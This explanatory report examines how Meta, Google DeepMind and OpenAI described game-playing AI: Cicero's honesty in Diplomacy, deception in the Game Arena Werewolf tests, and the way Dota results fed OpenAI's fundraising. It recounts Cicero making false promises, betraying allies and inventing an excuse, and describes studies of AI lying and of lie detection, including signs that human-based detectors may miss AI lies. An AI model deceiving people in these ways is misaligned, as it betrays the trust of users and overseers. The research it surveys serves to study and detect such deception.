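3. The language model wrote candidate messages to fit the intent.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

To teach the language model to follow an intent, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they implied. Because players lie, the moves they went on to make were not reliable labels, so the researchers trained the labelling program on a "truthful" subset of the games. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that they estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% most likely to do so. They did this so that the labels would match the messages'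 content and the planner could control what the language model wrote.

Cicero's messages were based on the move it intended to make that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". In their test, experts judged that 93% of its unfiltered messages fitted its plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the state of the board but no intended move. The test used only 126 situations, and the two experts had co-written the paper, though they did not know which version had produced each message.

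However, this kind of honesty applied only to the moment of speaking. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and nothing obliged it to tell an ally that the plan had changed. When it chose its final move, it maximised

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score from move a, τ(a) is the probability that a human player would make that move after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. A promise raises the probability of the promised move, so the second term gives Cicero some reason to keep its word. But the reason is weak. Suppose a promised move has a probability of 90% and a betrayal 1%. The difference between their logarithms is 4.5, and multiplying by 0.003 gives 0.0135. If scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero would betray its ally for any gain larger than about 0.014.

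Two other features weakened the link between what Cicero said and what it did. Its intended moves for later turns came from a program that imitated people, so its long-term promises were not based on the planner's choices. One filter also removed messages that would help an enemy, such as advance notice of an attack. Withholding a plan can leave an ally with a false belief, even though it is not lying.

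### What Meta said about honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

In the Science article, Bakhtin and colleagues attributed Cicero's success to controlling the dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They admitted that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but gave no figure for how often it kept its promises in the league. They presented honesty mainly as a means of winning, since people are more willing to cooperate with a player they trust.

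The Cicero paper made a claim about honesty, but Meta's announcement of 22 November (Meta, 2022) emphasised Cicero's ability to negotiate, persuade and win people over, and did not mention honesty. On a separate project page, Meta advertised a video about Cicero's strength "through its use of honesty". AlphaStar's safety claim, by contrast, had appeared in the announcements but not in the paper.

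The announcement did refer to alignment, saying that systems like Cicero raise "important social and technical challenges in aligning AI with human intentions and objectives". It also expressed hope that Diplomacy could be a "safe sandbox" for research on how people and AI interact. The most closely related result in the paper was that Cicero's language model usually followed the planner's intent. This is relevant to alignment because engineers need ways to control what a language model writes. But it does not protect the person reading the message, since a model that always followed the planner's intent would also lie whenever that intent required it. The supplementary materials acknowledged this danger, warning that the same technology might be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them, and called for more research before anyone used it in the real world.

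Meta's experiment also depended on players wrongly believing that all their opponents were human. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players in these games that one opponent was a machine. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they feared that players would treat a known bot differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, some people had tried to identify the program to attack it. The researchers told all the players afterwards and asked permission to publish the conversations.

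Journalists disagreed about Cicero's honesty. Vice ran the headline *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, while Popular Science ran *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* called Cicero "almost entirely honest" after a close reading of the Science article, and suggested that opponents could exploit its honesty.

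### The transcripts that critics found

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined records of Cicero's games and reached a much harsher verdict. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than the truth. The definition concerns behaviour, so it applies to a machine whether or not it has beliefs or intentions.

Park and colleagues take their main evidence from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, because Cicero planned the attack before it offered England protection. Elsewhere in the game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly proposed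 to Germany that they attack England.

Park and colleagues also describe a game in which Cicero, as Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They credit this example to Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, so Meta's team did not hide everything that went wrong.

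The transcripts refute the strongest claim about Cicero's honesty, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, which Park and colleagues attribute to another developer, Mike Lewis. The weaker claim in Science, that Cicero was "largely" honest, could still be true. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, and a few damning exchanges cannot show how common such messages were.

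The word "premeditated" is also open to dispute. Cicero held a separate conversation with each player and imitated human messages when it discussed later turns. It could therefore have promised incompatible things to Germany and England without any part of the program planning to trick England. This is only a possible explanation, and England would have been just as misled. The distinction matters for safety because preventing a system from planning lies requires different methods from making its promises consistent. The online essay *We need to talk about Cicero* later asked how the deception arose despite the developers' efforts, and pointed out that Meta's article had reported none of these incidents.

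The dispute reached a wider audience in 2024, when the journal Patterns published a version of the critics' paper. The New York Post's *Meta's AI system 'Cicero' learning how to lie, deceive humans* reported that Park called Cicero a "master of deception". Meta told the newspaper that its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to an article reposted on the blog Prophecy Update (2024). Meta's reply was a fair point about immediate danger, since the game allows lying and Cicero could do nothing but play it. But the reply did not address the charge that Meta had described Cicero's honesty inaccurately. It also fits poorly with Meta's 2022 announcement, which called the technology "relevant to many real world applications".

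### Measuring how often Cicero broke its word

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), at the University of Maryland and elsewhere, collected the figures that both sides had lacked. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, they ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining places. Unlike Meta, they told the players beforehand that they would face a bot. Cicero won 20 games.

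The researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from messages. They counted a broken commitment when a promised move was missing from the player's final orders. To measure persuasion, they asked people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed to be lies.

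| Measure | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient believed to be lies | 14.4% | not measured | 7.1% |
| Messages that the sender marked as lies | not measured | 5.3% | 2.0% |

(The figures in the last row divide the lies by the number of messages sent to each kind of player. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided them by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6% and makes the difference look larger.)

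By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did, although people suspected it of lying twice as often. Their suspicions are poor evidence, because people were bad at spotting lies and correctly identified only five lies in messages between human players. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". He attributed its strength to having seen a lot of Diplomacy and knowing which moves to make.

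The rates of broken commitments are shares of all messages, many of which contain no promise, so Cicero broke more than 0.76% of its promises. The detector was also unreliable. Only about half the cases it flagged were real broken commitments, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. If its error rates were the same for Cicero and for people, Cicero would still have a lower rate than people, but nobody knows whether they were the same. The detector checked only for specific moves and could not detect a false offer of alliance, which is close to what Park and colleagues had found in game 438141. But it also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments.

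The evidence supports a modest version of Meta's claim. Cicero was probably more honest than its human opponents about specific moves, but it sometimes misled them badly. Its developers had no adequate basis for saying it would never betray an ally on purpose. The label "master of deception" is wrong, because people broke more commitments than Cicero did and were about twice as good at persuading one another.

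Another experiment casts doubt on whether honesty or deception had much to do with Cicero's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, though the true effect might have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Messages might matter more against people, but the experiment included none. Even so, the result weakens both Meta's account of honest dialogue as a key to Cicero's performance and the critics' suggestion that deception helped it win game 438141 so easily.

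Meta made this scrutiny possible by releasing Cicero's code and giving the researchers access to more than 40,000 human games. The release also proved useful for detecting lies, which researchers study in other games such as Werewolf and poker. To help Cicero win, Meta had built a component that estimates how good a position is. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses that component to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. An offer is suspicious if accepting it would leave one player exposed and the other better placed to attack. Anthony and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that researchers could use Diplomacy to learn to detect manipulation.

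## How did Google DeepMind describe its games work in 2025 and 2026?

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's website for data scientists, launched Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play games against one another. They gave no safety reason for launching it. In February 2026, Google DeepMind added Werewolf, a game in which some players have to lie, and gave the platform a safety purpose. But the Werewolf leaderboard measures only how well models win, and successful deception raises a model's rating. In August 2026, the company published a long post on its games research that was again about making AI more capable.

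### The reasons given at the launch

Google launched Game Arena in response to problems with ordinary tests of AI. Language models learn from internet text, which may include a test's questions and answers. Many models also score close to 100% on older tests, which makes them hard to compare. The launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, argued that games have clear winners and become harder as opponents improve. It did not mention safety, and presented the platform as a measure of reasoning, planning and adaptation, which it likened to the skills needed in science and business.

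*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) credits the launch post to Olszewska and Risdal. According to the platform's technical report, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Kate Olszewska was one of five people whose discussion led to the platform, along with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The reasons in the launch post therefore came from someone involved from the start, though she may have had others that she didn't publish.

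On launch day, Kaggle promised "new frontiers for trustworthy AI evaluation" in a social media post that Chess.com reproduced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025). The phrase most likely meant tests that people can trust. MPost's *Kaggle Rolls Out Game Arena To Benchmark AI Through Competitive Strategy Games* (2025) described the aim as "evaluating trustworthy AI", which sounds more like safety research.

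MPost also mentioned Werewolf six months before the platform added it. It said games like this test abilities that matter to businesses, such as handling incomplete information and balancing cooperation with competition. It listed deception alongside planning and memory as skills that games test, and did not describe deception as a danger.

### What changed in February 2026

On 2 February 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it would add Werewolf and poker to Game Arena. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) wrote that games can help "evaluate agentic safety", meaning the safety of AI systems that act on their own.

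Kelly said Werewolf was meant to test the "soft skills", such as communication and negotiation, that AI assistants will need in companies, and to provide "a secure environment for agentic safety research". A model has to detect manipulation when it plays a villager and deceive others when it plays a werewolf, so researchers can study both abilities without harming anyone. Kelly called this research fundamental to building agents that protect people from bad actors.

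Other statements about the update emphasised capabilities. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026), published the same day, introduced the game as a test of reasoning, communication and collaboration, and said businesses needed agents that could negotiate. In a copy of the announcement that Kelly posted for software developers, Hassabis called for much harder benchmarks to test what models can do. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues credit the Werewolf tournament to staff guided by the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud, the company's business-computing arm, which fits the commercial purpose.

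There is a good case that Werewolf had a safety purpose from the start. The launch concentrated on chess, in which models have no opportunity to lie to one another. Werewolf players can lie, and everyone's role is known afterwards, so researchers can compare what players said with what they knew. Whatever the developers' first reason for choosing Werewolf, it is more directly connected to safety than StarCraft is.

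MPost's August 2025 article discussed Werewolf and deception without mentioning safety, which counts slightly against this explanation. But a short news report could easily have left out one of several reasons. The sequence of public statements shows that Google DeepMind added a safety purpose to its description of the platform, but not who proposed the addition or why.

### How Werewolf works

Eight language models play each game. Two are werewolves, and each is told who the other is. The villagers' side has four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor.

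At night, the Doctor chooses a player to protect, the Seer learns one player's role, and the werewolves choose a victim. In the morning, a moderator announces any death and reveals the victim's role. The survivors speak in turn, for at most two rounds, then vote on whom to exile. The villagers' side wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as other players.

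Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the usual rules gave the villagers an easy strategy. The Seer could reveal its role immediately, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. With Gemini 3 Pro controlling all eight players, the villagers' side won 73.4% of 500 games. The developers barred the Doctor from protecting itself, or the same player two nights in a row. They also rotated the order of speaking and voting, and ruled that a tied vote eliminates nobody. After these changes, the villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%. The developers wanted results to depend more on persuasion and deception, which also makes the game more useful for studying lies.

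The prompt states each model's role and instructs the model to put its team's victory ahead of its own survival. At every turn, the model writes reasoning that the other players cannot see and a public message or action. A model playing a werewolf lies because its role requires it. The game tests how well a model can deceive but provides little evidence of whether the model would deceive a user who wanted an honest answer.

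### What the leaderboard rewards

The Werewolf rating starts from each model's win rate in each role:

v(m, r) = games that model m won in role r / games that model m played in role r

The developers then compare two models, a and b, in the same role:

margin = v(a, r) − v(b, r)

Yui and He (2026) analysed the platform's games in *When AI Deceives, It Looks Nothing Like Human Deception* and found that Gemini 3 Pro won 44.6% of its games as a werewolf, while GPT-5 mini won 13.6%.

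The developers combine the margins by treating the evaluation as another game. Two players each pick a model and try to outdo the other's choice. A third picks the role and tries to maximize the difference between the models. The solution is a correlated equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each combination of two models and a role so that no player expects to gain by departing from its assigned choice. The developers use the equilibrium that spreads the probabilities most widely. A model's rating is its average performance against the rivals and roles drawn from this equilibrium, after an adjustment for uncertain win rates.

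This calculation does not penalise lying. A model that gets better at winning as a werewolf will generally get a higher rating, especially if models differ widely in that role. A werewolf might also win by choosing its victims well, so the win rate does not measure deception alone. But talk probably matters a lot. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a 2023 study of Hoodwinked, a similar game, in which stronger models deceived more effectively mainly because they argued more persuasively.

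When Kelly announced the leaderboard, it showed each model's rank, rating and average cost per game, but no separate measure of safety. Over 31,472 games, Gemini 3 Pro came first and GPT-5 mini last. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted poor "deceptive persuasion" among GPT-5 mini's weaknesses, which makes sense in a ranking of skill, though the same result might be reassuring in a safety test.

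A single rating also hides a difference that matters for safety. Suppose the werewolf and villager roles count equally, and one model beats its rivals by 10 points as a werewolf but only matches them as a villager, while another does the reverse. Both average 5 points above their rivals, but a developer who wanted a safeguard against manipulation would prefer the better villager. Skill in the two roles may be separable. *Carrot-Parsnip*, which describes a much simpler game about finding a hidden opponent, reports some evidence that models better at detecting deception are not necessarily better at deceiving.

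The Game Arena team published each role's contribution to the rating, so other researchers can compare the two abilities. It also tracked "identification precision", a measure related to how well players identify their opponents, which was about 0.65 for every model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues decided against using it to rank models because players often vote with the group to avoid suspicion, even when they privately suspect someone else. That objection is sound, but the decision left winning as the platform's only measure of how well models detect manipulation.

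Measuring dangerous abilities is a normal part of safety research, and a test of deception has to measure skill at lying. Werewolf tests both deceiving and detecting deception, but its presentation emphasized detection. Kelly praised the two leading Gemini models for noticing inconsistencies between other players' claims and votes, without mentioning how well they lied. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* likewise said that Werewolf tests whether models can detect manipulation, but not that it also tests their own ability to deceive.

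### Safety results from Game Arena

The technical report, published in September 2026, repeats that Werewolf offers a "secure sandbox for agentic safety research" but presents no safety experiment. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published one elsewhere using the platform. It has released the game records, including models' private reasoning where available, which others can use for safety research.

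Mingxuan He and an AI agent named Yui used these records to study 882,510 messages by eight models. Yui designed and ran the analysis, and Mingxuan He set the direction and wrote the article. All eight models wrote longer messages and used more first-person pronouns when they played as werewolves. Earlier research had found that people use fewer such pronouns when they lie, so a lie detector based on human habits might fail on AI systems.

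Yui and He also concluded that the best deceiver shows the fewest signs of deception. Gemini 3 Pro, the most successful werewolf, added few hedging words such as "maybe", and its messages were close in tone to its private reasoning. But by their figures, it also had the largest increase in first-person pronouns. Across the eight models, those that hedged more as werewolves tended to win less, with a correlation of −0.64. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong roughly one time in ten.

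A more serious problem is that Yui and He compared roles rather than comparing lies with true statements. *WOLF*, a 2025 study designed to measure deception statement by statement, found that werewolves made deceptive statements in only 31% of their turns. A werewolf under suspicion may also say "I" more often just because it has to defend itself.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) supports this caution with games played in Chinese. Giving a model a werewolf's identity and goal changed its language even when the public conversation stayed the same, but the researchers did not take this as evidence of a special mechanism for deception. They also give an example of a misleading word count. When a werewolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", a dictionary of emotional language counted "too", although the word revealed neither emotion nor whether the accusation was false.

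Yui and He acknowledge that their article is a blog post about a toy setting and that its correlations do not prove causation. The article does show that researchers can use Game Arena's data to ask safety questions.

### Studies that set out to measure deception

Researchers who start with a question about deception usually measure something other than who won. In *WOLF*, speakers judge the honesty of their own statements, and every other player judges whether each statement is deceptive. Across 100 games and 7,230 statements, 71–73% of the other players' accusations of deception were correct. *WOLF* directly measures how well players detect manipulation, which Game Arena's rating does not.

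Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used the game Among Us in 2025. Most players are crew members who carry out tasks, while a few hidden impostors try to kill them and avoid exposure when the players meet to vote. According to *Lies We Can See*, the researchers tried to detect deception from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes. One method was the linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in those numbers. If such probes work outside games, developers could use them to catch a deceptive model whose words seem innocent.

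*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the same game software to build a harder test for these detectors. Its Werewolf data contain 1,673 true and 1,673 false statements from the werewolves' side, and the same numbers from the villagers' side. To get enough false statements from villagers, the researchers replayed moments from the games and told the model to assert a particular falsehood. This balance provides a control that Yui and He did not have. A detector that has only learned to recognise werewolves will do badly on the test, because it will flag their true statements and miss the villagers' false ones.

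Even this design depends on a judge that looks for falsehoods, and such a judge could miss equivocation. *Lies We Can See* cites a 2026 study of Among Us by Milkowski and Weninger, who found that models deceived mostly by equivocating and seldom told outright lies.

*LieCraft*, by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, opens with its safety motive, the risk that models will deceive people as they become more independent and human oversight declines. It then presents a new game meant to overcome the limitations of earlier ones. *Multi-Agent KTO* opens with what AGI will require and uses Werewolf to train better players. Werewolf can be used for safety research or for training better players, and Game Arena's developers chose to measure skill.

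### What "safe" meant in EVE Online

In June 2026, Google DeepMind offered funding for research on the safety of interacting agents, so it was still interested in the subject after the Werewolf announcement. But when Moufarek and Bolton surveyed the company's games research on 21 August, they did not mention Game Arena or repeat the 2019 safety claim about AlphaStar.

Moufarek and Bolton described two newer projects. The first, SIMA, is an agent that follows instructions in many different video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The second is a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a game in which thousands of people trade, form alliances and fight in a shared universe. They list four abilities that the game requires of AI: learning continually, remembering over long periods, planning far ahead, and dealing with many other agents. They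 call these abilities essential for "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems.

The research will begin in an offline copy of EVE Online, which Moufarek and Bolton call "a safe sandbox, separate from live players". Here "safe" means that the AI agents cannot disrupt anyone's game. That is a sensible precaution while researchers develop more capable agents, but the post describes no test of whether those agents are safe. Kelly's announcement, by contrast, described a secure environment for studying dangerous behaviour.

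Moufarek and Bolton also say that the company works with game studios to develop SIMA "safely and responsibly", but they don't explain how the partnerships make it safer. The plan for a later stage of the project, described in the same post, is closer to a safety purpose. Researchers plan to use another game, EVE Frontier, to study how people and AI agents can coexist. Hilmar Pétursson, the head of Fenris Creations, says in the post that this could help people understand coexistence before they face the same questions in real life. The research could be valuable for safety, depending on what the researchers measure.

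In October, Google researchers reported that four Gemini 4 agents had finished Minecraft without human help. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* quotes them on the difficulty of keeping to a coherent plan for more than a day. Keeping to such a plan is an achievement in capability. A fifth agent watched the session, partly to check that the others did not cheat.

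## Did game results, or the safety language around them, win support for capability work?

OpenAI's work on Dota 2 helped convince its founders that they needed far more computing power, and a victory in 2017 prompted them to discuss how to raise the money for it. OpenAI's promise to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit also helped it attract donors and staff. But no document released so far shows anyone giving a laboratory money or computers because of a safety claim about a particular game result.

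OpenAI's founders sometimes discussed Dota, safety and fundraising in the same email, so these links are easy to confuse. The emails are public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early donor, sued the company in 2024, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of the emails in its defence, and others came out through the court. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

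### Self-play in public and in private

On 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, sent Musk and Brockman a progress report in which he called self-play "a key path to AGI". He reasoned that competing agents always face opponents of about their own ability, so they can get ahead only by becoming "more and more intelligent, without bound". He argued that researchers get "something out of nothing" because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

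OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a blog post from later that year, makes much the same case to the public. It describes how the researchers trained the sumo wrestlers and other simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues later attacked. At first the robots earned rewards for standing and moving forward, but the researchers gradually reduced those rewards to zero, until only the result of the match counted. The robots learned to tackle, duck and feint without being rewarded for those skills. A robot trained at sumo could also stay upright in a simulated wind that it had never encountered.

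The researchers wrote that they had "increasing confidence that self-play will be a core part of powerful AI systems". They left out the term AGI and the idea of unlimited intelligence, but did not replace them with a safety reason. They ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

OpenAI trained each robot against a variety of opponents because some robots had learned to beat particular opponents and then failed against new ones. It presented this only as a cure for overfitting, which means learning the training examples too specifically to cope with anything else. It could easily have given a safety reason, since DeepMind presented a similar remedy as useful for safety when it announced AlphaStar in 2019.

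OpenAI gave no safety reason for its 2019 hide-and-seek experiment either. A team of hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite reward. Both teams could move objects and lock them in place. As they trained against each other, they developed six strategies and counterstrategies, including building shelters. OpenAI concluded that such competition "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior".

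The agents also found unintended ways to exploit the simulated physics. In the post, the researchers described this as one difficulty of building environments, without mentioning its relevance to safety. The abstracts of the papers behind the two posts do not mention safety.

The charge that safety motives were added after the fact therefore doesn't hold for either post. OpenAI said publicly that self-play would lead to more capable AI, and Sutskever had already made the same claim more boldly to Musk in private.

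### How Dota 2 raised the demand for computing power

Brockman testified that focusing on Dota had been his idea, according to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026). The first bot trained on 16 processor cores. Brockman said the team then doubled the number of cores every week, and the bot became twice as good each time. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he told the court.

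The weekly doubling can't have lasted long. By June 2017, Sutskever reported more than 1,000 cores for each experiment. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* gives 128,000 cores for OpenAI Five, the 2018 system that played the full five-a-side game. That is only seven more doublings in about a year. "Twice as good" also has no obvious meaning for a game-playing program. But the documents from 2017 support Brockman's main point, that the bot kept improving as the team added computers.

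Self-play makes this kind of growth unusually easy. More computers can play more games, so the system never runs out of material to learn from. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the work was engineering, trying to scale up algorithms OpenAI already had.

Sutskever drew a general lesson from this in his June report, estimating that 95% of progress in AI came from being able to run big experiments quickly. The 1,000 cores were only enough for a very small neural network playing the simplified, one-against-one version of Dota. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within one or two months to carry out its projects. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

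A month later, Sutskever sent a fuller argument for spending more. He observed that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of what they were doing if an experiment takes longer, and they train a bigger model if it takes less time. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. With that much computing power, he thought, researchers could find the algorithm for AGI after another two to four years of experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation".

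He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. He also told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI would need more funding as its results became more impressive.

The email was partly a sales pitch, and some of its forecasts were much too optimistic. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he promised a complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a neural network) by the end of August. But the email predates the dispute, and it shows that games were central to OpenAI's internal case for buying computers.

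OpenAI got some of this computing power from Microsoft at a discount. In a filing quoted by PC Gamer, Musk's lawyers say that he personally called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing for the Dota project, and that Nadella agreed. This is the most direct documented case of a game project obtaining resources, though the account comes from Musk's own lawyers and credits him with the help.

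In an earlier draft agreement, from September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In return, it wanted to attract software developers to its cloud service and have OpenAI help promote it. The draft mentioned OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity but contained no safety requirements. Musk said the promotional terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped them.

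### What followed the Dota victory

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's bot beat Danil Ishutin, a well-known professional, in a one-on-one match at The International, the annual Dota championship. That night Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." According to The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI*, Brockman explained the phrase "triggering event" in court, testifying that Musk had said earlier that a major public achievement would mean it was time to create a for-profit company.

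Altman gave a similar account, testifying that Musk was impressed and immediately said they needed to "figure out how to get way more capital" (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, AP). Sutskever told the jury that the victory began the discussion about a for-profit.

Messages from 2017 show that the discussion began before the Dota victory. On 13 July, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk that day. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right at the start but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They also planned at the meeting to announce the Dota result around The International, and Musk suggested a match against the best player on the winning team. The victory therefore prompted the founders to act on plans they already had, and they had arranged for the match to take place in front of a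 large audience.

The Dota result brought in little money at first. The founders spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Zilis's notes from late August show that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. But Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control of the company, at least initially. Brockman and Sutskever objected that this could give one person absolute control of AGI. On 20 September, Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others made a firm commitment to stay. According to OpenAI's lawyer, he had already stopped his quarterly $5 million donations in May, before the Dota match.

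OpenAI's leaders kept citing Dota when they asked for support. In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman argued for a major expansion of the laboratory. He called self-play in a competitive environment a "credible path" and wrote that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. He also reported that people he and Sutskever had spoken to were willing to donate, and that there was a "very large appetite" for investing.

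Zilis sent Musk another update on 23 April 2018, after talking with Altman, who was planning a first round of investment within four to six weeks. He expected most of the money to come from Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, and perhaps some from companies. Under a separate heading, Zilis wrote that the five-player Dota bot was doing better than expected. Its sharp improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

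This evidence is second-hand, since Zilis was reporting what Altman said about other people's fears. She did not say that the Dota results had attracted the investors. A month earlier, she had written that four or five large companies "apparently seem willing just for access reasons", presumably access to OpenAI's technology. The April email does suggest that some OpenAI staff saw the Dota bot as a warning. If so, the game result was relevant to safety because it alarmed people, and OpenAI was not using it to reassure anyone.

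PC Gamer reports that Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, which makes Dota 2, gave OpenAI more than $20 million and was the only member of its informal advisory board in 2018. The Dota project may have attracted him to OpenAI, but the article does not give his reasons or the date of the gift.

Microsoft invested the largest sum, putting $1 billion in 2019 into a new OpenAI company that limited investors' profits. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at his company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. O'Brien reported that Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. OpenAI told Microsoft that more data and computing would make OpenAI's systems far more powerful.

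According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Scott also recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube, but nothing that suited Microsoft's commercial interests at the time. OpenAI used the same training software and algorithms for its robot hand as for the Dota bot, so the game project contributed indirectly to what Scott saw. But nothing in his account suggests that a game result, or a claim about its safety, decided the matter.

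Dota is therefore better documented as a reason for wanting money than as a reason anybody provided it.

### What the witnesses had to gain

All the main witnesses had money or reputation at stake. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reported that Brockman held shares worth nearly $30 billion and had invested none of his own money. Musk's lawyer read the jury an August 2017 journal entry in which Brockman calculated that a for-profit could bring him $1 billion. Brockman therefore had a strong interest in telling the jury that computing costs made a for-profit necessary. Piedmont Exedra described him as polished and seemingly anxious to get his side across.

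Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. It helped his case to show that his money and contacts had built OpenAI, and that he gave them to support a charity. In 2023 he said he had donated $100 million, but in court he accepted a figure of $38 million. Altman was defending his company and his own honesty, which former colleagues had questioned under oath. Microsoft was itself a defendant. Zilis worked with OpenAI while keeping Musk informed about it, and she is the mother of four of his children.

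Sutskever's evidence about Dota is somewhat more persuasive because he was no ally of Altman's, having told OpenAI's board in 2023 that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. Yet both men said the Dota victory led to the search for capital, and Musk's own lawyers agreed that the project had needed more computing power. Emails from June and July 2017, written before anyone was preparing for a trial, confirm this.

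The emails have weaknesses as evidence too. OpenAI chose which ones to publish in 2024 and blacked out some passages, including one at the start of Musk's "triggering event" message. The court's collection is broader but also incomplete.

On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle which side was right about OpenAI's motives. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

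### What OpenAI's mission brought in

OpenAI's founders discussed safety before they had any game results. On 24 June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement," and Musk agreed to the whole plan. OpenAI therefore cannot have adopted safety as a general aim in order to justify Dota.

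The founders also knew that a good cause would help them recruit. When they were drafting the public announcement in December 2015, Musk told Altman that its "whole point" was to attract top talent. In their drafts of the opening, both men promised to benefit humanity as a whole and to keep AI out of the hands of a few, but neither used the word "safety".

A few days later, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He asked Musk to let him raise everyone's pay by $100,000–200,000 a year. He later reported that the recruits were in good spirits and were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The day after the launch, OpenAI gave each member of the founding team another $100,000. The mission probably helped OpenAI hire people for less than its competitors would have paid, but the founders did not rely on it alone.

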